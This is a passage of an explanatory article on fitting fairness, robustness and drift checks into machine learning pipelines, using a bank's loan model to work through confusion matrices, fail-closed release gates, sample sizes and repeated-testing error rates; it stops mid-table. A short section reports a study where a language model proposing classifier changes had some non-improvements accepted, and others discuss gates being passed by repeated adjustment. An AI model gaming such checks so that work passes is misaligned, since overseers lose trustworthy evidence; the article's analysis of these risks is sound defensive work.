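# Why responsible-AI assessments are hard to add to machine learning lifecycles without changing model development

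## What is a responsible-AI assessment, and where does it fit in a machine learning lifecycle?

A responsible-AI assessment is a structured check of aspects of a machine learning model other than its overall accuracy. It examines whether the model treats groups of people unequally, whether small changes in its inputs greatly change its output, whether anyone can explain its decisions, and whether it still fits the conditions in which people use it. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. A model can be right most of the time and still make most of its mistakes at the expense of one group, so overall accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether it is fit to use.

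Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts how likely an applicant is to repay a personal loan. If the predicted chance is high enough, the bank approves the loan automatically.

### The nine stages

Engineers divide the life of such a model into stages, together called the machine learning lifecycle. One common division has nine stages and comes from *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of software teams at Microsoft.

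The first is requirements, when the bank decides what to predict and what type of model suits the problem. It could also decide then what would count as unfair, though teams often don't. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute and found that projects either omitted such requirements or stated them as broad objectives that nobody could verify. For example, a colleague could test "The model must be fair" if it were rewritten as "The model must approve creditworthy men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other."

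The next four stages deal with data. The bank collects records of past loans and cleans them, removing duplicates and entries that make no sense. It labels each loan as repaid or defaulted. These labels are the ground truth, the actual outcomes that the bank will compare with the model's predictions. In feature engineering, staff turn the raw records into inputs for the model, such as an applicant's debts divided by their income. All four stages can affect fairness. A bank that discards incomplete files may exclude recent immigrants more often than other applicants, and a postcode may carry much the same information as ethnicity.

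In training, engineers fit the model to the labelled records. In evaluation, they test it on loans kept out of training. In deployment, the model goes into the bank's application system, and in monitoring, the team watches it there for errors. The stages don't always run in order. Amershi and colleagues drew arrows from evaluation and monitoring back to every earlier stage, so a bad result can send a team back to gather different data or rethink its goals.

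Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 people at the bank ING for *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* and concluded that the standard lifecycle models, including Microsoft's, leave out feasibility studies, documentation and model risk assessment. Microsoft's nine-stage model also has no separate stage for a responsible-AI assessment, so someone has to attach it to one of the existing stages.

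### What MLOps automates

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the set of tools and practices that automate the testing, release and monitoring of models. People disagree about exactly what it covers. Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 198 academic and industry sources in *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* and found eight types of definition. The most common type, found in 34 sources, defines MLOps as continuous integration and delivery extended to machine learning, which means testing and releasing small changes often and automatically.

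At the bank, software might clean new repayment records each month, retrain the model on them, and test it on loans held out of training. If the new model does well enough, the software packages and deploys it, logs its inputs and predictions, and raises an alert when they start to look unusual. This chain of automatic steps is the pipeline, though in many companies people still label data by hand, and a manager often supervises the decision to deploy.

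"Well enough" normally means better than a baseline model or above a fixed threshold, which Eken and colleagues describe as the common way to validate a model. An assessment seems easy to add at this point because the pipeline already computes a number and compares it with a limit, and a fairness measure looks like another number to check.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | Question for the loan model | Where it usually runs |
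|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do approvals or errors differ between groups? | Evaluation, sometimes again in monitoring |
| Robustness | Does a decision survive noisy, unusual or manipulated inputs? | Evaluation |
| Explainability | Which inputs produced this refusal, and do they make sense? | Evaluation, and for single decisions after deployment |
| Drift | Have applicants, or the link between their finances and repayment, changed since training? | Monitoring |

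A fairness check compares groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The bank therefore needs to know that attribute for the people in its test data, even if the model doesn't use it as an input.

Drift needs its own check because the damage can go unnoticed. If a recession starts, people with the same income and debts as before may default more often, and the model will keep approving them. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while the figures that operations staff ordinarily watch, such as processor and memory use, stay normal.

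The right-hand column reflects habit more than necessity. One method in the same review searches a database, before anyone trains a model, for suspicious dependencies between attributes such as race and outcomes such as loan approval. The review also covers a system that spots struggling students, which its operators monitor for demographic bias while it runs. In medicine, researchers have used explanations as part of a safety argument, with clinicians judging whether a model's reasons are medically plausible.

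### Measuring unfairness in the loan model

Fairness checks rest on simple counting. Say the bank tests its model on 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and that for the moment it somehow knows which of them would repay. In group A 60 would, and in group B 40. A "positive" prediction is a prediction of repayment, which leads to approval. Sorting people by decision and by outcome gives a confusion matrix for each group:

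| Decision and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 54 | 30 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 6 | 10 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 8 | 12 |
| Refused, would default (true negative) | 32 | 48 |

The model is right about 164 people of 200, or 82%. Three rates say more about who bears the errors.

- The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the bank approves. It is 54/60, or 90%, in group A and 30/40, or 75%, in group B.
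- The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the bank approves. It is 8/40 in group A and 12/60 in group B, so 20% in both.
- The false discovery rate is the share of approved people who would default. It is 8/62, about 13%, in group A and 12/42, about 29%, in group B.

The last two ratios have the same numerators but lead to opposite conclusions. People who would default have the same chance of approval in either group, but group B has more of them, so a larger share of its loans go bad.

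Two measures each reduce such a table to a single number. *Common fairness metrics*, a documentation page for the Fairlearn software toolkit, defines the demographic parity difference as the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which groups receive the positive prediction. The bank approves 62% of group A and 42% of group B, so the difference is 0.20. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the gap in true positive rates (0.15) and the gap in false positive rates (0), so it is 0.15.

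These measures can disagree sharply. A perfect model would approve the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay. Its equalised odds difference would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would still be 0.20, the same as the flawed model's. Whether that 0.20 counts as unfairness depends on why fewer people in group B would repay, and on whether the bank thinks it should lend as though both groups repaid at the same rate. According to Fairlearn, demographic parity is a sensible measure when the data misrepresent the world or record an unjust pattern, but may mean little otherwise. Equalised odds instead assumes that the labels are a good measure of what the bank cares about.

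The bank can't fill in the table, because it learns who repays only among people who received a loan. This problem is usually called *selective labels*. Before release, the bank can test its new model on past borrowers, some of whom the new model would refuse, and work out all three rates. But the old procedure had already approved all of these people. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses a similar bank to illustrate that a fairness guarantee within such a selected population may not hold for everyone who applies.

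After release, the assessment becomes harder because the bank can see only the two "approved" rows of the table. Everyone in those rows who repays was approved, so the approval rate among them is 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows formally that a gap in true positive rates measured only on accepted applicants is always zero, whatever the real gap. A monitoring dashboard built that way would show no gap even for a model that refuses a quarter of the creditworthy people in group B. The bank could use a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model's errors on refused applicants would distort the result, especially for a group that the bank refuses more often. The bank can still measure the demographic parity difference, which doesn't require outcomes, and the false discovery rate, which concerns only approved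 people.

### Reporting, blocking and repairing

Once the bank has its 0.15, it can do three quite different things with it.

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard combines fairness measures, error analysis, explanations and tests of what happens when inputs change. According to *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*, users attach these dashboards to models they have already registered, so the assessment comes after training. Staff can then export the results as a PDF scorecard. *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* suggests that managers give data scientists target values for accuracy and fairness, and that data scientists use the scorecard to win approval for deployment. The people who read the scorecard decide whether a poor score stops deployment.

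The bank can also use a release gate, a pipeline step that blocks a model's release unless the model meets stated conditions. Engineers can write those conditions as policy-as-code, meaning rules that software checks automatically.

Or the bank can repair the model, which is a different kind of work. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 341 papers on reducing unfairness in models that sort people or cases into classes. Of these, 123 change the training data, 212 change the training procedure, and 56 change the outputs of a model that is already trained, with some papers counted more than once. The last approach, called post-processing, leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, the bank might lower the approval threshold for group B. The other 285 papers offer only methods that require changing the data or the training. These counts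 show where researchers have looked for remedies, but not which methods work best.

Adding assessments "without changing model development" assumes that reporting and blocking will be enough. A separate team can do both with only a finished model, some test data and a limit, without touching anyone's training code. But blocking a faulty model doesn't fix it. If the gate blocks the new loan model, the bank keeps using the old one, or loan officers, and the applicants in group B benefit only if that alternative treats them better. Someone must eventually change how the model is developed, unless a new decision threshold is enough to fix the problem.

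### Where researchers put their mechanisms

Nirujan and colleagues studied how researchers have turned the principles of responsible AI into working parts of a production pipeline. Their search of six databases returned 2,590 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 2,131 by title and abstract, read 455 in full and kept 29. They found 11 more by following citations backwards and forwards, and four by manually searching conferences and workshops from 2026, for a total of 44 studies.

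Deciding what to include was hard. Two reviewers screened the papers, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (zero for chance, one for perfect agreement), was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and only 0.28 on full texts. They settled the conflicts by discussion, and another pair might well have chosen a somewhat different 44.

The review then maps the studies onto the nine Microsoft stages, and a study can count at several. Deployment has 34 studies, monitoring 30, training 23, and evaluation and requirements 22 each. The data stages have fewer: 11 for collection, nine for cleaning, four for feature engineering and one for labelling. Although deployment and monitoring have the most, half the studies address requirements, the first stage. Most of these are studies of audit and compliance, which have to start from a rule. Researchers focus on writing rules at the beginning and enforcing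 them at the end, and pay much less attention to how the data were produced.

Some of this comes from the search terms. A paper had to contain a term such as "monitoring", "drift", "audit" or "logging", which favours work on the later stages. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, searched more broadly for responsible-AI tools and found nearly the reverse. Of the 226 tools they gathered, about 36% came with evidence that somebody had checked their usability or effectiveness. Among the tools with such evidence, 60% addressed statistical modelling and 54% data processing, compared with 23% for deployment and 27% for monitoring.

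The two maps conflict less than they seem to. Kuehnert and colleagues classed each tool by the stage it is about, not the stage at which people use it, so a document describing a model counts under modelling even if people read it only after release. Many tools examine data and models, but the studies that connect such tools to a running pipeline mostly do so near its end. Nirujan and colleagues found that many of these studies offer designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings.

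For the loan model, the most worrying gap is at the labelling stage, which has only one study. The bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the labels are missing those outcomes, and a gate at deployment computes its error rates from the same labels.

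## How does an automated check decide whether a model is released?

An automated release gate compares a model's evaluation results with a written rule, and the pipeline releases the model only if the rule allows it. The evaluation results for the bank's loan model, for example, were a demographic parity difference of 0.20 and an equalised odds difference of 0.15.

### From registration to monitoring

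The process starts in a model registry, a catalogue where a company stores each version of a model. When a data scientist registers version 12 of the loan model, the registry can automatically start a job that evaluates it, so nobody has to remember to run the evaluation. Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, the documentation for a commercial machine learning platform, describes a simple job with evaluation, approval and deployment steps.

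The evaluation step runs the model on labelled test data. A fairness gate needs separate results for each group, and pipelines don't always produce them by default. TFX, a pipeline toolkit from Google's TensorFlow project, includes the Evaluator, a component that tests a new model against criteria developers choose. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* explains that developers can name "slices" of the data, such as men and women, and the Evaluator then tests each one. If they name none, it tests only the overall results. In that case, the loan model could pass on its 82% overall accuracy without anyone checking its results for group B.

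The job then compares the results with the rule. Engineers can bury the rule in the evaluation code, or they can write it as policy-as-code and keep it in a file of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Open Policy Agent, a program that takes facts as structured data, evaluates rules against them and returns a decision. The bank can then test the rule like any other software and change it without touching the training code. In plain language, its rule might be:

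```
REFUSE if any required result is missing
REFUSE if the results belong to another version of the model
REFUSE if demographic parity difference > 0.05
REFUSE if equalised odds difference > 0.05
ASK A PERSON if any group has fewer test cases than the set minimum
OTHERWISE allow release
ALWAYS store the decision, the results and the version of this rule
```

Version 12 fails this rule on two counts. Software applies a rule consistently whether or not the rule is a good one, so it would block even a perfect model, whose demographic parity difference would also be 0.20.

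If version 12 had passed, it would have gone to an approver. In the Databricks design, the first run always fails at this step because nobody has approved the version yet. The approver reads the results and clicks a button, which tags the version "approved", and the job resumes. Databricks labels this mechanism experimental. After approval, the bank could send 1% of applications to the new model, then 10%, and check the results before switching completely.

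The pipeline also keeps a record. The TFX Evaluator produces a detailed evaluation and a "blessing", a true-or-false value that the release component can use as its signal (TensorFlow, 2021). An auditor who wants to know a year later why a model failed needs the detailed evaluation as well as the blessing.

Teams monitor a model after its release, but often without a fairness check. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that the open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 evaluate a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial tool, recalculates bias measures from live data on a schedule and alerts staff when they leave an allowed range.

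### Missing and inconclusive evidence

The first line of the bank's rule matters when a test result is missing. Suppose the file with applicants' sex fails to load, so the fairness test doesn't run. A gate that checks only for bad results would find none and release the model. Engineers call a gate "fail-closed" if it blocks the release in this situation.

Ordinary software tools can undermine a fail-closed gate. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which proposes gates for work done by AI agents, gives an example from GitHub, a service for storing and testing code. A GitHub project can require a check to succeed before anyone merges a change, but GitHub also accepts a check marked "skipped" or "neutral". The evidence check must therefore report a failure when evidence is missing. The proposed design also blocks a release if a digital signature on the evidence is invalid or a log doesn't match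 the evidence that cites it. It requires the company to protect the rule and the program that evaluates it, since anyone who can edit the rule can release any model.

Some evidence is inconclusive, for example when a test set is too small to measure the gap between groups precisely. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, defines a gate with three outcomes. The gate deploys the system if the tests pass and cover enough of its behaviour, blocks it if they fail, and calls for manual review if the tests are inconclusive or cover too little. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also has three outcomes, but the middle one is quarantine, which keeps a model out of use without permanently rejecting it.

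If the evaluation job breaks on the day the bank needs to replace a faulty model, a fail-closed gate will block the replacement. The bank could let a senior manager override the gate in an emergency, but it would then have to monitor how often managers did so.

### Stricter gates for riskier models

A company may want stricter release requirements for a model that refuses loans than for one that sorts its internal email. One framework in the review by Nirujan and colleagues matches the requirements to the model's risk. High-risk models need a fairness evaluation, explainability checks and human approval, while low-risk models go through a lighter process. This saves work, but someone has to assign the risk level, and a team in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower one.

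Commercial platforms often let the customer decide how strict the checks are. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) examined tools for building hiring models and found that Dataiku and DataRobot rely on users to configure and enforce fairness limits. In one test, DataRobot still produced automated output from a model with an equal opportunity gap of 0.823. Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so this gap means the model identified most of the suitable candidates in one group and few in the other.

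### A gate for heart-disease models

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a release gate and tested it on models that predict heart disease. The gate blocks a model if either the demographic parity difference or the equalised odds difference between men and women exceeds 0.05 on validation data. After release, the pipeline retrains the model if a 30-day drift statistic, which measures how far the inputs have shifted, exceeds 0.20. As their main result, they report cutting the demographic parity difference from 0.31 to 0.04 "without retuning".

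Hossain and colleagues retrained the model "without retuning", which means they kept its hyperparameters, such as the number and depth of decision trees. They reweighted the training data, giving each patient a weight of one divided by the share of their sex among patients with the same diagnosis. If men made up 80% of the patients with heart disease, each of those men would have a weight of 1.25 and each woman with heart disease a weight of 5. After weighting, heart disease is equally common among men and women in the training data, so the model is less likely to learn to predict it more often for men.

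They used three datasets, and needed the repair on only one:

| Dataset | Patient records | What happened | Fairness results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | Failed the gate, then passed after reweighting | Demographic parity difference 0.31 before, 0.04 after; equalised odds difference 0.00 before, 0.03 after |
| Statlog | 270 | Tested predictive performance only | None |
| Kaggle | 70,000 | Passed without repair | Demographic parity difference at most 0.021; equalised odds difference at most 0.034 |

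The repair therefore depends on the smallest dataset with fairness results. Hossain and colleagues trained on 60% of the Cleveland records and validated on 20%, or about 61 patients. With so few patients, a handful of predictions could decide whether the model passes.

The Cleveland figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. An equalised odds difference of zero means that the original model had the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) for both sexes. In that case:

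demographic parity difference = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in disease rates between the sexes)

The whole parity difference of 0.31 came from a real difference in recorded disease, not unequal error rates. TPR − FPR can't exceed one, so the disease rates must have been at least 31 percentage points apart. After the repair, the error rates differed by at most 0.03. For the parity difference to fall to 0.04 on the same patients, the product in the formula could be no more than 0.07, and TPR − FPR no more than about 0.23. The Cleveland data contain similar numbers of sick and healthy patients, so a model that weak would be right about two times in three at best, yet the reported accuracy is 86%. Hossain and colleagues write that they ran the first audit before training, so the "before" and "after" figures may not describe the same patients or even the same kind of prediction.

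They also report that the model was still useful after the repair, but their evidence for this is weak. They used net benefit, a score that goes up for each sick patient a model flags and down for each healthy one. On the Kaggle data, at a risk threshold of 15%, the original and repaired models both scored 0.412. Treating every patient scored 0.411, so neither model added much benefit.

The paper is best read as a demonstration on stored data rather than in live use. Its abstract gives results "in production", but the drift result comes from a 30-day simulation, and the paper names no hospital or service that used the model. One passage also reports a production demographic parity difference of 0.07 as compliant, although the gate's limit is 0.05. The fairness audit took 41 seconds, which shows that the computing takes little time.

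When the gate rejects a model, the pipeline starts retraining, but the gate doesn't change the training method. Training the same way on the same data would probably reproduce the same gap. The model passed because the researchers changed how they trained it.

### Earlier designs and how well researchers have tested them

Before Hossain and colleagues, *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) described such checks in a pipeline. Its system scores models as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs. It searches for the smallest change to a person's details that would reverse the model's decision. If lowering only the requested amount turns a loan refusal into an approval, the explanation is simple and the explainability score rises. The robustness score rises if reversing decisions takes large changes. For fairness, the system compares each person with the most similar person in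 another group and counts the pairs that receive different decisions. It subtracts the number of pairs that favour one group from the number that favour the other, so equal numbers cancel out.

A product owner sets a minimum for each score after assessing the risks, and the pipeline releases only models that meet every minimum. ComplAI also combines the scores into a single "trust factor", which would be a poor basis for deciding releases. In a test on medical insurance data, the model with the lowest fairness score (63 out of 100) had the highest trust factor (88) because its strong results on other measures outweighed its unfairness.

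De and colleagues also tried ComplAI on a loan model trained on 615 applications. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) was 88%, but it did badly for women and even worse for unmarried women. De and colleagues concluded that it wasn't fit to deploy. People made this decision by reading the results, so the case doesn't test the automatic gate. The researchers say ComplAI was already in use in-house, but their experiments used datasets such as Boston house prices and iris flowers.

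In *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI*, Billeter, Denzel and colleagues (2024) assigned six principles to stages of the lifecycle and automated checks for two of them, reliability and transparency, in a pipeline for image-recognition models. A change to the data starts retraining and evaluation, which includes tests on artificially distorted images. They discussed fairness, another of the six, but didn't implement a check for it. They also found that most explanation methods need a person to interpret the output, so a pipeline can't monitor them automatically. An automated check can therefore confirm that an explanation exists much more easily than it can confirm that the explanation makes sense.

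In about three years after ComplAI, designs gained signed evidence, stricter treatment of missing results and machine-readable rules. Testing of these designs has advanced less. Few of the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed show long-term use in real production, though they warn that their maturity ratings are a matter of interpretation, because studies use words such as "deployment" differently. Even the detailed results are often about speed. One phishing detector in the review noticed drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests per second. That is impressive engineering, but a bank can't judge from it whether a gate will improve its lending. To find that out, researchers would need to follow a gate for years and record how many models it blocked, how often managers overrode it, and what the developers changed afterwards.

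### What the bank has to supply

A pipeline that checks only accuracy may lack what a fairness gate needs: data on protected attributes, enough labelled test data for each group, a justified threshold, stored evidence, and a person with the power to decide whether the model is released.

Protected attributes raise the most legal difficulties. If the bank records applicants' ethnicity for a fairness check, someone could leak or misuse it. EU data protection law prohibits the use of special categories of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, except on listed grounds. Sex and age aren't in these categories, so the bank can compare men and women more easily than ethnic groups.

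The EU has widened the exceptions in amendments to its AI Act. These took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough, limit re-use, secure the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Deletion is hard to combine with a gate that tests a new model every month. The bank might keep group totals and delete individual records, but it would then need fresh data for the next model. In January 2026, EU data protection authorities listed this use of sensitive data among their key concerns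 about the proposal, the legal news site Mondaq reported.

Labelled test data for each group take time to collect. An accuracy check can pool everyone, but a fairness check needs enough people in the smallest group, and combinations such as unmarried women are smaller still. The bank must wait months or years to learn who repays. To avoid the problem of selective labels, it would also have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

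A threshold costs little to type and a lot to justify. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) includes a sample rule that refuses a model if its disparate impact is below 0.80, and says that this number is only illustrative. Disparate impact is usually the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's, and it can reverse the verdict of a limit on the difference:

| Approval rates | Difference (limit 0.05) | Ratio (minimum 0.80) |
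|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6% | 0.04, pass | 0.60, refuse |
| 90% and 80% | 0.10, refuse | 0.89, pass |

Lawyers, lending staff and data scientists have to agree on which measure suits the decision and how large a gap they can defend. Hossain and colleagues describe their own limits as pragmatic choices.

Storing evidence takes little disk space but needs careful engineering, because the evidence bank has to link each result to the exact model, data and code that produced it. Engineers often do this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Many teams don't even save the results. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study of 85 open-source projects that used responsible-AI libraries. The developers routinely logged training metrics but rarely logged fairness measures.

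The person who decides whether to release a model needs time, knowledge and enough authority to delay the launch. Databricks lets a company stop a model's owner from approving it and require separate approvals from teams such as legal and security. Each approval adds delay, and approvers may disagree. According to Nirujan and colleagues, technical staff tend to judge a model by its average performance across a population, while business staff and specialists in the field may care more about whether individual decisions fall on the right side of a cut-off.

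## How often does a fairness check pass the wrong model?

The gap that a release gate measures is only an estimate, because a different sample of applicants would give a different figure. The gate will therefore sometimes block a fair model and sometimes release an unfair one. Before testing any model, the bank can work out how often each error will occur.

### One test with 100 people in the smaller group

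Suppose the gate allows the true positive rates of two groups to differ by at most 0.05. The test set contains 2,000 people in group A and 100 in group B who would repay, and the bank knows who they are. Only these "actual positives" count towards the true positive rate.

If a model's true rate in a group is p, and the n actual positives are a random sample, the measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two separate samples add up, so the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) is:

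SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

If both true rates are 0.80, the variance of the measured gap is 0.16/2,000 + 0.16/100 = 0.00168, and the standard error is 0.041. The limit of 0.05 is 1.22 standard errors from the true gap of zero. Under a normal distribution, the gate will block a fair model about 22% of the time because the measured gap exceeds the limit in one direction or the other.

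Now suppose the true rates are 0.80 and 0.70, a gap of 0.10. The standard error of the measured gap is 0.047, and the model passes if the measured gap is at least 0.05 too low. That happens about 14% of the time.

Almost all of this error comes from group B. Doubling the sample from group A would barely change the rate of false failures, while having 280 actual positives in group B would cut it to 5%. A model whose true gap is exactly 0.05 would still pass about half the time, whatever the sample size.

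### Asking for better evidence

A confidence interval shows the range of true gaps that fit the data. Researchers disagree about how a gate should use it because they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, count a gap between groups as a violation only if it is unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, object that an unfair model can then pass because the sample is too small to show that the gap is real. They use a test from drug regulation, in which a model passes if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the limit and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is recorded as insufficient information and the model does not pass.

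Suppose the bank's model approves 80% of the actual positives in group A and 73 of the 100 in group B. The simple gate blocks the model because the gap of 0.07 is more than 0.05. Ferrara and colleagues' approach finds no violation. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −0.005 to 0.145, so Huang and Hooker's rule returns "insufficient information", which seems the most accurate description of what the bank knows.

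Their rule needs a lot more data. The table compares it with the simple limit, holding group A at 2,000 actual positives. The fair model has true rates of 0.80 in both groups, and the unfair one has 0.80 and 0.70.

| Actual positives in group B | Simple limit blocks the fair model | Simple limit releases the unfair model | Interval rule releases the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 14% | almost never |
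| 280 | 5% | 4% | about 25% |
| 755 | 0.3% | 0.4% | about 80% |

With 100 people, the interval is too wide to fit inside the limit even if the measured gap is zero. If 40% of group B would repay, as in the earlier loan example, the bank needs nearly 1,900 applicants from group B to find 755 who would repay.

These figures also suggest that the minimum group size in the bank's policy should count actual positives, not applicants. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) notes that the number of positive cases in the smaller group is the effective sample size for this kind of gap. It adds that a clean audit result looks the same whether no disparity exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

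A minimum group size leaves people in smaller groups without statistical protection, so someone has to review their cases individually. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that when a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before their test can detect a disadvantage. Audits may come to need fewer labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) simulates estimating gaps in true positive rates from 1,000 labelled records and 20,000 unlabelled ones. Such methods normally need the labelled people to resemble the rest, but a bank's past borrowers don't resemble the applicants it refused.

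The standard error also has to be right. Huang and Hooker tested whether 34 car insurers in Illinois used rating factors that stood in for race. With the usual formula for the standard error, the test flagged none of them. A corrected formula accounts for the fact that a pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer. With it, the test found a statistically significant effect at all 34 insurers, and at 16 the effect was also large enough to flag. The data described postcode areas, not individual customers, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence against any insurer.

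Inconclusive results are common even with large test sets. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) audited models on income, employment, mortgage and hospital data, using test sets of about 20,000 to 76,000 records and a limit of 0.05. In 17 of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, the 95% interval contained the limit. Zhang and Chu then ran the same models with less precise arithmetic, as companies do to save money. This changed six of the 17 uncertain verdicts and none of the other 43. However, they made this comparison after seeing the results, and they found an exception at a different decision threshold.

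In a separate test, a larger language model classified people as employed or not. The full-precision version failed the fairness check with a demographic parity difference of 0.057 between men and women, while a compressed version passed with 0.042. But the compressed version classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%, and it failed too when Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed. A bank should therefore test the version it will run and treat a narrow pass as weak evidence of fairness.

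### Many checks and many attempts

A gate usually checks several measures for several attributes. If a fair model faces 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-failure rate, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If all 20 checks always agreed, the chance would be 5%. Real checks overlap because they use the same people and related measures, so the chance for a real gate is probably between 5% and 64%.

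The same problem can affect a single measure of the largest gap between groups. If ten groups each have 100 actual positives and a true rate of 0.80, chance alone would put the highest and lowest measured rates about 0.12 apart on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that measures based on the largest gap exaggerate disparities in this way, and that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, often miss the true value. Some teams drop small groups to reduce the noise, but this excludes people who may already be marginalised. Lum and colleagues instead correct an estimate of how much performance varies across groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) limits the expected share of flags that are false. Corrections like these make small real gaps harder to detect.

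The unfair model is more likely to pass if developers can repeat the check. If it has a 14% chance of passing each time, it has a 53% chance (1 − 0.86⁵) of passing at least once in five independent attempts. This assumes that every attempt uses a new random test set, that the true gap stays the same, and that developers learn nothing from earlier failures.

Few pipelines give a model five independent attempts. Resubmitting the same model on the same test set normally produces the same result, so it gains nothing. Slightly different versions are tested on the same 100 people in group B, so their results are correlated, and five attempts raise the chance of a wrong pass by less than five independent ones would. But developers who know the results can adapt to them. The unfair model approves about 70 of those 100 people and needs to approve about 75 to pass. A team that keeps adjusting the model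 until it approves five more of them may pass the check without improving anything for future applicants.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a release gate that budgets for this. After 32 pass-or-fail answers there are 2³² possible sequences of answers, and a developer could choose a different next model after each sequence. The test set has to be large enough to be reliable for all of them. Their basic formula, for a 99.99% chance of measuring accuracy within a given margin, gives these requirements:

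| Use of the test set | Labels needed, margin 0.05 | Labels needed, margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | about 1,800 | about 46,000 |
| 32 models, results hidden from developers | about 2,500 | about 63,000 |
| 32 models, developers learn each verdict | about 6,300 | about 157,000 |

After the 32nd model, the system requires a new test set and releases the old one to the developers. The system measures accuracy and changes in predictions, not fairness. A fairness version would need test labels from each group, which the bank would struggle to collect every month.

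Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested a similar idea in a system where a language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. Under some existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes weren't real improvements. Sun and colleagues cut this to zero by revealing only which change, if any, the system had accepted, and by dividing the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions. Final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. However, later changes must show a larger improvement to be accepted, and developers can't see why a model failed, which would be a serious drawback for a bank trying to repair one.

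There is evidence that reusing a test set does less damage than this theory allows. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared settings chosen on the test set with settings chosen on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it barely changed which models ranked best. On one image benchmark, both methods produced the same result in 48% of runs, nearly always because they picked the same settings.

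This is more reassuring for accuracy than for the bank's gate. Fregonara and colleagues measured accuracy over whole test sets and focused mostly on rankings. The gate uses only 100 people and a fixed limit, so five decisions can reverse its result. The bank could reuse a large test set for a while, but it should keep a fresh one for the final release decision.

### Why measures conflict

More data makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't determine which measure to use. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula that links the main measures. It uses a group's base rate p, here the share of people who would repay, and the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved people who would repay. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate.

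In a group of N people:

- true positives = TPR × p × N
- false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N
- false positives ÷ true positives = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, which follows from the definition of PPV

Putting the first two lines into the third and rearranging gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Take a PPV of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
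|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Approved, would repay | 350 | 210 |
| Approved, would default | 233 | 140 |
| Would default in total | 500 | 700 |
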